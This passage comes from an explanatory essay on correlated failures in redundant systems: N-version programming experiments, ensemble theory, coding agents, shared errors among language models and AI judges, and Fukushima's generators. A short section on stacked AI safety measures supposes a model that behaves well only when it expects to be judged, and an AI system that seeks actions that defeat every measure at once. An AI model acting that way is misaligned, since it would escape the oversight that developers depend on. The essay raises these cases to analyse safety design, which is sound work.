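The conclusion changes if one method is known to be much worse. Suppose B fails on 20% of A's hard cases and on half of another 10% of cases. B's worst cases are different from A's, but the AB pair still fails together 0.2% of the time, twice as often as two programs made by A. Two mediocre methods can, however, beat two programs made by the best one. If C and D each fail about twice as often as A but have separate hard cases with a difficulty of 0.2, they fail together only 0.004% of the time.

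Littlewood and Miller proved that when a system needs only one of its programs to succeed, it is best to spread the programs evenly over equally good methods. With five programs and three methods, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no such simple rule for a vote of two out of three, where mixing methods can increase failures. Suppose three rare kinds of case each make up 5% of the total, and each always defeats a different two of three methods. Every method then fails on 10% of cases. A vote among three programs, one made by each method, fails on 15%, because each rare kind defeats two of them. Three programs made by any one method would fail on only 10%.

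### Forecasts whose errors cancel

Programs that give right or wrong answers can only cover for one another, but numerical forecasts can also cancel one another's errors. For the average of several forecasts, an exact identity shows how much they gain. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit it to a 1994 paper by the physicist Anders Krogh and the engineer Jesper Vedelsby:

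squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose the truth is 10 and two forecasts are 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The forecasts average 11, and each lies 3 away from that, so their spread (the average squared distance from 11) is 9. The squared error of the average forecast is 10 − 9 = 1.

The identity holds because each forecast's error is its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms add up to zero over all the forecasts because the forecasts' differences from the average do.

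If the forecasts had been 12 and 14, their squared errors would again have been 4 and 16. But both would have been too high, so their spread would have been only 1 and their average would have had a squared error of 9. Averaging helps most when some forecasts are too high and others are too low.

The spread is never negative, so the average forecast is at least as good as a typical member, but it can be worse than the best one. If one forecast is exactly right at 10 and the other is 14, their average is 12, which is off by 2.

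Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call the spread among predictions *ambiguity* and point out that it can be measured on data without known answers. We can measure today how much the forecasters disagree about tomorrow, but we can't measure their average error until we know the outcome. A small spread may mean only that they are all wrong in the same way.

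It is tempting to read the identity as advice to make the forecasts as different as possible. But moving the forecasts from 8 and 14 to 4 and 18 raises the spread from 9 to 49 and the average squared error from 10 to 50, so the average forecast is no better than before. Wood and colleagues generalise this point to models trained on data. If someone trained a model many times on different samples, its *bias* would be the squared error of its average prediction, and its *variance* would be the scatter of its predictions around that average. Apart from noise that no model can predict,

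expected error of the ensemble = average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected spread of the members around their combined prediction. The same form holds for several other measures of error if the method of combining matches the measure. For cross-entropy, a common measure of error for predicted probabilities, the matching method is a normalised geometric mean.

More diversity reliably reduces the error only if bias and variance stay the same, as they do when one adds members of the same kind. Wood and colleagues trained decision trees on random resamples of Californian housing data, and found that all the improvement from adding trees came from diversity. Changing the members themselves affects bias, variance and diversity. In a test on handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones but made more errors,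 because the larger networks had much less bias and variance. Random forests add further randomness to each tree. On the housing data, this increased the trees' variance, but the extra diversity more than made up for it, and the squared error was 0.28, compared with 0.30 without the added randomness.

Diversity also can't remove an error that all the members share. For models of the same type, it can at most cancel the variance, and the bias remains. In the large ensembles of decision trees trained on housing data, almost all the remaining error was bias. Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should manage the trade-off between bias, variance and diversity instead of maximising diversity.

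Disagreement is not guaranteed to help a majority vote. Suppose three voters split two to one. If the majority is right, disagreement helps, because the group makes no error even though a third of the votes are wrong. If the majority is wrong, the same amount of disagreement hurts, because the group is wrong even though only two-thirds of the votes are. Wood and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong answers, the effect of diversity depends on what the correct answers are, whatever rule is used to combine them.

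### When the mix of cases changes

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, distribution shift leaves the difficulty of each case as it was and changes only the weights in the average. Nobody knows the difficulty of every single case, but engineers can sort cases into classes, test the programs on each class, and calculate

probability that both fail ≈ the sum, over all classes, of (share of cases) × (failure rate of A) × (failure rate of B)

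If conditions change, they can keep the failure rates for each class and update each class's share of cases. The estimated failure rate for the pair is usually too low, because cases within a class also differ in difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator use the estimate to cap the reliability anyone may claim for the pair.

Suppose hard cases increase from 10% to 50% of the total in the earlier example. A single program now fails 5.05% of the time instead of 1.09%, and two programs made by the same method fail together 0.50% of the time instead of 0.10%. Joint failures have increased fivefold, but their rate has fallen from 8.4 times to twice what it would be if the programs failed independently. An engineer who tracked only that ratio would think the pair had become safer.

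A tiny share of hard cases can raise the number of programs needed to meet a strict reliability target. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs must vote to keep the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. The number rises from nine to twenty-one when the share of cases that can cause a failure rises from one in 100,000 to seven in 100,000 and some of the added cases are more difficult.

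Reweighting covers only the classes that somebody thought to test. Suppose that 1% of cases are of a new kind on which every program fails half the time, regardless of the method that produced the program. Two programs fail together on a quarter of these cases, which adds 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points, to the rate of joint failure.

| Mix of cases | One program fails | Both fail, same method | Both fail, methods with separate hard cases |
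|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 1.09% | 0.10% | 0.002% |
| Each program finds half of cases hard | 5.05% | 0.50% | 0.010% |
| Original mix with 1% new cases | 1.58% | 0.35% | 0.25% |
| Half hard, with 1% new cases | 5.50% | 0.75% | 0.26% |

When the new cases are added to the original mix, they cause 72% of joint failures for two programs made by the same method and 99% for two made by different methods. Their share grows as the methods better cover each other's known weaknesses. Adding them shrinks the benefit of a second method from a 48-fold reduction in joint failures to a 28% reduction. The Ariane 5 trajectory was a more extreme case of the same kind because it was certain to make both units fail.

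The programs' individual failure rates reveal little about the rise in joint failures. Adding the new cases to the original mix makes each program fail about one and a half times as often, but makes programs built by different methods fail together about 120 times as often. Even one new case in 12,000 would double the joint failures of these two programs, and a trial of 1,000 cases would have a 92% chance of including no new cases.

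## Test whether the parts fail on the same cases

Programs from separate teams, or models from separate companies, may still share weaknesses. To find out, the tester runs every part on the same cases and records which cases each part fails and what wrong answer it gives.

The next step is to compare the number of shared failures with the number that independence predicts. If part A fails on F_A of T cases and part B on F_B of them, then

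expected shared failures = F_A × F_B / T

Suppose two fraud detectors check the same 10,000 fraudulent payments, and A misses 200 while B misses 150. If their misses are independent, they should share about 3. The real number will differ a little by luck. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, give the variance to expect:

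variance = F_A × F_B × (T − F_A) × (T − F_B) / (T² × (T − 1))

The standard deviation here is 1.7. If the detectors share 45 misses, that is about 25 standard deviations more than expected, so luck can't explain it. The last step is to trace the shared failures to their causes, because the count alone isn't enough to identify what to fix.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the best-known test of this kind, examined a central assumption of *N-version programming*. In this method, separate teams write versions of the same program and the system follows the majority. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system. Each program had to examine up to 100 radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide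 whether to launch an interceptor.

Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The programs that passed then ran on a million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. If an unusual radar event occurs every ten minutes, a million cases represent about twenty years of operation.

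Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent failures would produce about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault in a preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

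The overlap varied enormously from pair to pair. The table applies the formula above to some of the counts that Knight and Leveson published.

| Programs | Failures of each | Shared failures expected | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

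Programs 8 and 20 were individually far more reliable than 6 and 22. But a system that needs only one of its two programs to work would have failed 323 times with 8 and 20, and only 15 times with 6 and 22. Someone choosing a pair of backups should therefore check how often both programs fail on the same cases, and should confirm the choice on fresh tests, because the best of 351 possible pairs probably did well partly by luck.

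Voting still reduced failures about 19-fold. The published counts imply that individual programs failed on an average of 702 of the million tests, while votes among three programs failed on an average of about 37. If the programs had failed independently, a three-program vote would have failed on about one test, so the correlation removed most of the theoretical benefit.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

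Shared failures need to be counted directly, because programs with the same mistake can fail on different tests. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests. Conversely, some programs with seemingly unrelated faults failed on the same tests.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. A more disciplined experiment at UCLA, with programs in six languages, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

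In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but published no test of whether the programs failed on the same cases. Their own programs were also more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA studies that reported failure rates. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, so it arguably left less room for variety than Knight and Leveson's short one. When UCLA tested its programs again after acceptance, it found five more faults, two of which were identical. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that ordinary testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions.

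The best answer to the charge of sloppy method is a NASA-led repetition of the experiment. Four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. In 921,000 tests, these programs did not fail independently either. Their average failure rate was 0.6%, and voting among groups of three programs reduced it to 0.02%.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority of the programs make similar errors. If three programs give three different answers, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has failed. Each side is right about some systems. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and turned the lights red if they disagreed, which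 is safe because a train can stop. An aircraft about to land can't safely stop and wait.

Knight and Leveson also complained that critics overstated their conclusions. They had concluded only that the versions did not fail independently on this problem, and that calculations that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming never works.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

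Producing 27 versions of a program used to be too expensive for almost any real project, but AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and went on to the million main tests.

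Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was larger within each language. Programs in the same language failed together on 419 tests for each of Python, Rust and Pascal, compared with an expected 24, 5 and 3. Many pairs of programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

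Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 2, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 4.25. If the permitted radius is 3, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

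Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. If 18 of the 48 programs make the circle mistake and fail on the same 419 tests, 31% of the groups contain at least two of them, which gives the same average of about 131. On the same assumption, votes of five would reduce the average only to about 111.

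Much of the drop from 387 to 131 also comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 56% of all the failures. The other 47 averaged 173 failures each. Voting protects well against a bad program that nobody has identified, but screening with 1,000 tests instead of 200 would almost certainly have caught this one.

A comparison with the 1986 experiment is only rough, because the two experiments generated their random tests differently. Individually, the AI programs failed about half as often as the students' programs, but votes of three AI programs failed more than three times as often as votes of three student programs. The students made many different mistakes, while the agents mostly made the same one. Ron and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results show that a vote beats a program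 chosen at random, but not that it beats further testing of a single program, since more than half of the single programs had no failures to remove.

Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in a broader study, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 competitive programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and calculated how much a majority vote would gain if the remaining failures were independent. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of that gain, and votes among five achieved 44%. The share of problems solved with no failed tests rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five.

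When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly at all. Even the best pair of models, at 97%, did not beat the best single model, at 98%. The study left out the largest models available and focused on problems of medium difficulty, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. But any designer can compare a group with its best single member, and should do so before adopting the group.

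Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used the grid's overall dimensions to judge whether its cells were connected and ignored how the cells were arranged. Programs that fail differently on one set of tests may therefore still fail on the same cases in the next.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

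When two models get the same question wrong, they endanger a majority vote much more if they also choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens by taking only the questions that both models got wrong and counting how often their answers matched.

On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options to choose from, random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company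 Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong together in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both aspects in a measure called CAPA:

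CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The score is zero for independent models and one for models that always agree. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models had higher scores, even when they compared only models from different developers.

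Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another, a common practice when there are too many answers for people to check. If the judge has the same misconception as the model it grades, it marks the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't reward the right answer.

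Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had reversed their order. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, but after an adjustment for accuracy the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Leaving the judge out of a ranking is therefore not enough to make the ranking fair. The safest check is to compare each judge's marks with known answers for each model it grades.

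Even a large panel of AI judges can fail on the same cases. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 models judged how pairs or sets of sentences relate in three datasets. All 32 disagreed with the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been far below one in each dataset. The panel's majority vote beat the best single judge on only one dataset. Switching to another type of AI judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

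Similar errors can also affect people who never see the models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

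### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Two models may fail on the same question because they share something, such as training data, or because the question is hard for all models. A simple overlap test can't separate these explanations. Goel and colleagues largely dismissed the second because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different view after reanalysing the leaderboard data. Garg was also one of the authors of the study by Kim and colleagues. They used *item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

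probability of a correct answer = Φ(a × ability + d)

Here d is higher for easier questions, a measures how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Adjusting for difficulty substantially reduced the excess agreement between models on both leaderboards, and made it slightly negative for some pairs. The excess had arisen mostly because models tended to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

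Jo and colleagues demonstrate a weakness in the adjustment, which is that it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these seemed to have almost no excess agreement, although they probably share much of their design and training. The excess among OpenAI's models rose when they added models from other companies, because a question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard until some other model answers it correctly. Excess agreement is therefore hardest to detect among similar models, where it matters most.

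Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough adjustment can explain away any pattern of shared failures. If an analyst can give each question as many hidden properties as needed, the models will always appear independent after adjusting for those properties. Finding no excess shared failures therefore means little unless the analyst can justify the adjustment on other grounds. Jo and colleagues recommend comparing several reasonable adjustments on a varied set of models and investigating any conflict between the results.

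This advice gives different results on the two leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 349 models in the earlier study, a more detailed analysis sorted the models into groups that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some real similarity remains. On the other leaderboard, they can't tell whether the models are independent or all so alike that the similarity can't be detected.

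One way to avoid the circularity is to measure difficulty without the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) sorts items into three levels according to how much human annotators disagreed about them. It then simulates judges who vote independently within each level. If the real vote does worse than the simulated one, the paper attributes the gap to dependence that difficulty doesn't explain. But three levels are coarse, so differences in difficulty within a level can still look like dependence. People and models may also find different items hard.

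### Shared difficulty still defeats a vote

A correlation between failures can be harmful even when case difficulty explains it. In the previous section's example with 10% hard cases, the two programs failed independently on each case, so a test that adjusted for difficulty would find no excess of shared failures. But they failed together 8.4 times as often as expected from their overall failure rates. The unadjusted count of shared failures is therefore the one to use for predicting how often a system will fail.

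*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from *Fermi estimation*, the rough calculation of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. For any given question, the deviations of individual answers from their average were practically uncorrelated. But models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and the average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Combining 15 models did not reduce the bias at all, though it would have reduced it by a factor of nearly four if the errors had been independent across models.

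Taking more votes from a single model does not help on misleading questions. But *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that when there are several possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any other answer. It can win with 40% if the other votes are scattered among wrong answers, but not if 45% go to one of them. This is another reason to record which wrong answer each part gives.

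The right remedy depends on why the parts fail together. If two models share errors because they have a common origin, replacing one with a model of different origin should help. If the questions are hard for every available model, a replacement will make the same errors, so it is better to work on the hard cases themselves. The designer can supply missing information, add tests for those cases, or send the cases to a person. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a sentence in the specification explaining the smallest enclosing circle, or a few tests with three points almost in a line, might have prevented most of the shared failures.

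Using models from different companies does not always make their errors more independent. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models descended from the same original training run agreed on 42% of their errors, and models from different training runs agreed on 44%. The comparison covers only 36 pairs, but it gives no reason to expect that changing lineage would reduce shared errors much in that group. On the larger leaderboard, however, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was about 7 percentage points higher within companies.

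A tester can tell the explanations apart by giving the cases where the parts failed together to something quite unlike them, such as a human expert or a conventional program that calculates the answer. If the alternative succeeds, the cases were hard only for parts of the existing kind, and it may be a good backup. If it fails too, the trouble probably lies in the cases, the instructions or the answer key.

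### Failures too rare to test for

All these tests worked because joint failures were common enough to observe. Systems that lives depend on often have to be far more reliable. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system allowed one failure per billion ten-hour missions. It would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

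Testing each program separately and multiplying the failure rates works only if the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish independence at such low rates. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, any given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours, and a majority vote, which fails when any two programs do, fails about three times as often. If joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing none. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

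Experiments can therefore refute independence, as the 1986 experiment did, but they can never confirm it for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli see only two options, and they like neither. Society can accept a reliability requirement low enough to test, or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment and rely on other kinds of argument. Without assuming independence, we can conclude from a million random tests with no joint failures only that, at 95% confidence, joint failures occur in fewer than about three cases per million. This bound holds only while the system meets the same mix of cases as in the tests.

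## Choose differences that are worth their cost

If joint failures are too rare to show up in tests, a designer has to predict which differences will prevent them. A good first step is to list everything each part depends on. Two diesel pumps from different manufacturers will still both stop when the fuel runs out. Replacing one with an electric pump removes that shared need, unless the electricity comes from a generator that burns the same fuel.

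### The generator that kept running at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the grid. The emergency diesel generators started, but within an hour a tsunami left only one supplying power. The *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident* (2011), from the American industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, puts the highest wave at 14 to 15 metres, but the plant's design allowed for only 5.7 metres.

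Most of the generators were cooled by seawater, and the pumps that supplied it stood only 4 metres above sea level. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, describes one of these generators in *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*. A safety circuit was set to shut that generator down 60 seconds after its seawater pump stopped. Units 2, 4 and 6 each had one newer, air-cooled generator with no such circuit.

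Of these three generators, only the one at unit 6 kept supplying power. The other two stood above ground level, but their distribution equipment was below ground and flooded. Unit 6 stood 3 metres higher than units 1 to 4, and part of its distribution system survived. High ground alone was not enough either, since all four water-cooled generators at units 5 and 6 failed.

| Cooling | Units 1–4 (ground at 10 m) | Units 5–6 (ground at 13 m) |
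|---|---|---|
| Seawater | None supplied power | None of four supplied power |
| Air | Neither of two supplied power | The only one kept running |

Operators used the surviving generator to cool the reactor and spent fuel at unit 6, and later at unit 5. *Factors of the Accident*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, lists unit 6 as the only unit that kept any AC power. The reactors at units 1, 2 and 3 lost cooling, and their fuel was damaged.

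Air cooling removed one shared need, but the generators at units 2 and 4 still depended on equipment in a basement. According to TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)*, nine of the twelve generators at the nearby Fukushima Daini plant stayed dry, but six of those nine became unusable because water reached other equipment, such as power panels and pumps. A designer who compares only the generators will miss such weaknesses.

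Reactor designers often go further and use different physical principles for the same broad purpose. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, lists shutdown rods, boron in the cooling water and a concrete containment building. The boron still works if a rod jams, and the building can still contain radioactive material that leaks. But this kind of difference is getting harder to find. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, note that alternatives without software, such as simple sensors, are disappearing for many functions. A temperature sensor and a pressure sensor that run the same software may fail together even though they measure different things.

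### Separate teams and forced differences

For software, the shared needs include the specification, the tests and the programmers' knowledge. Bishop reviewed experiments from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that the specification was the main cause of faults shared by several versions. In a German experiment, the specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. The tests had removed most of the ordinary programming errors but few of the misunderstandings of the specification.

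In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program from the same requirements. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from a gap or ambiguity in those requirements. Five of the faults affected one program each, and two affected two programs.

Changing the programming language doesn't remove this shared cause. Bishop reports fewer faults in programs written in highly structured languages, but little connection between the choice of language and the faults that versions shared. The coding agents in the previous section likewise made the same geometry mistake in different languages. Giving each team its own specification might help more, but the specifications may then describe slightly different systems. Bishop expects most projects to do better with one good specification written in a precise notation.

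A manager can also *force* diversity by requiring the teams to use different algorithms, architectures or methods. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, this can reduce joint failures by giving the teams different hard cases, which separation alone does not do. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended that formula to teams that are not completely isolated:

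probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B + average covariance from shared influences

A shared influence is anything unpredictable that affects both teams, such as a change of deadline or the choice of test cases. If the client brings the deadline forward, both teams have less time and both programs are likely to be worse. The last term is then positive, even if the teams never speak to each other.

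Testing is an example of how to manage such an influence. Suppose a set of tests has a 50% chance of including a certain difficult case. If it does, the programmers find and fix any fault. If it doesn't, each program has a 20% chance of failing on that case.

| Tests | One program fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One set, used on both programs | 10% | 2% |
| A separate set for each program | 10% | 1% |
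| Both sets, used on both programs | 5% | 1% |

Using a single set of tests doubles the joint failures because both programs miss the same repair. Salako and Strigini proved that for two teams that work in the same way, replacing one shared influence with two independent ones of the same kind never increases joint failures on average. The proof applies only if the change leaves each program as good as before, so it does not cover cancelling the shared tests. In this example, it is best to write two sets of tests and run both on each program. That would be less safe if a test contained a wrong answer, since the programmers might then change both programs to match it.

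Isolating development teams from each other also has drawbacks. Salako and Strigini report that Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 airliner because strict separation would have hindered communication within the development team. They consider the choice between strict separation and no diversity too stark. Telling both teams about an error in the specification creates a shared influence, but may improve both programs enough to reduce joint failures. They also suggest letting the teams choose their own algorithms, provided they choose different ones.

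These theorems show which arrangements are better if their assumptions hold, but they can't show that two algorithms have different hard cases in a particular project. Bishop describes one way that two programs can avoid failing together. In tests of early versions of the reactor programs, certain faults in one program always produced a 1 instead of a 0, and the matching faults in the other always produced a 0 instead of a 1. These faults could never cause a joint failure because only one of the two answers can be wrong in any given case.

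### Personas and models in AI teams

The easiest way to vary a team of AI agents is to give each copy of a model a different *persona*, an instruction such as "You are a careful logician". Using several underlying models takes more work. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of variety separately and together, keeping the number of agent calls equal. Teams of two to sixteen agents, built from three small open models, voted on answers to questions from seven tests of reasoning and knowledge.

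| Team | Accuracy at the best team size |
|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues also measured how much the agents' written answers differed, using an index that is 1 when all the answers in a team are alike and rises as they diverge. On the ARC test, giving agents personas raised the index from 1.20 to 1.35, while using different models raised it only to 1.25. But personas improved accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points, while different models improved it by 2.5. The personas had mostly changed how the answers looked, so someone who chose a team by how varied its answers seemed would have chosen personas, even though different models improved accuracy more.

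Personas helped more when the underlying models also differed, adding about 5 points to the accuracy of the mixed teams. They may be worth adding to a mixed team, though the evidence is modest. Scores on several tests move in steps of 0.8 points, which implies only about 126 questions each, so small differences on a single test could be due to chance. The figures for one-model teams are also averages over the three models, so they don't show whether the mixture beats a team made only of the best model. A developer who knows which model is best needs that comparison.

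### Stacked AI safety measures

AI developers also combine different safety measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine this strategy, known as *defence in depth*, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They analyse how far seven alignment techniques share seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a real chance of failing. If every technique had the same failure modes, combining them would provide no extra protection.

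For example, a developer may train a model on ratings from people and then on ratings from another AI system. Both kinds of rater judge the model by the behaviour they see, so a model that behaves well only when it expects to be judged could satisfy both. A tool that examines the model's internal activity does not depend on behaviour in the same way, so it is more likely to fail on different cases than the raters do, although it has its own weaknesses.

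Suppose three safety measures each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses were independent, together the measures would miss only 0.1%. If a fifth of each measure's misses come from a kind of action that defeats all three, together they would miss about 2%, and a fourth measure with the same weakness would hardly help. The figure could be much higher for an AI system trying to evade the measures, because it can look for actions that defeat them all. A developer can use an analysis like Dung and Mai's to identify where techniques might fail together, but needs tests to estimate how often they do.

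### What a second design costs

The most obvious cost is building and maintaining the extra design. In the lecture notes *Software Design Techniques*, Johnson remarks that cost makes systems with more than two versions very uncommon. Coordination also takes time. Bishop reports that in one NASA experiment, each team sent an average of 150 questions about the specification, which overloaded the project coordinator. In a later experiment the average was 11.

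Different programs can also produce different results that are both correct. If two trains approach a junction, a signalling program can safely stop either one, but if two programs each stop a different train, the system needs a way to choose between them. Designers can make the programs compare results at key points, but this restricts how differently they can work.

A less visible drawback of diversity is that each design gets less use. Suppose a hidden fault appears on average once in every 1,000 machine-years. In a fleet of 1,000 identical machines, it will appear after a year on average, and engineers can then repair every machine. If the fleet instead has four designs with 250 machines each, a similar fault in one design will take four years on average to appear, and the engineers have four sets of faults to find. Identical machines are better when faults appear one machine at a time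 and leave time for repairs, but worse when one shock can trigger a fault in all of them at once.

A second program can recover some of its cost through testing, because the two programs' outputs can be checked against each other. Bishop reports that when researchers retested the English, Norwegian and Finnish programs by comparing their outputs, they found 31 of 33 known faults. They also discovered that the supposedly perfect final programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. In two other experiments, comparison found about as many faults as more laborious methods did. A company might therefore find it worthwhile to commission a second program for testing even if it installs only the first.

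### One good version or three ordinary ones

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that buying a second and third version of a program is better than spending the same money on improving the first, especially where failure is expensive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, summarise his argument as a claim that three programs of ordinary quality under a majority vote will fail less often than one state-of-the-art program, even though the three programs' failures are correlated. Hatton also expected this advantage to grow as reliability targets rise.

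The computer scientist Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2001. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha asked how best to spend a fixed amount of time and money, and almost always preferred one reliable program to three programs that vote on the result.

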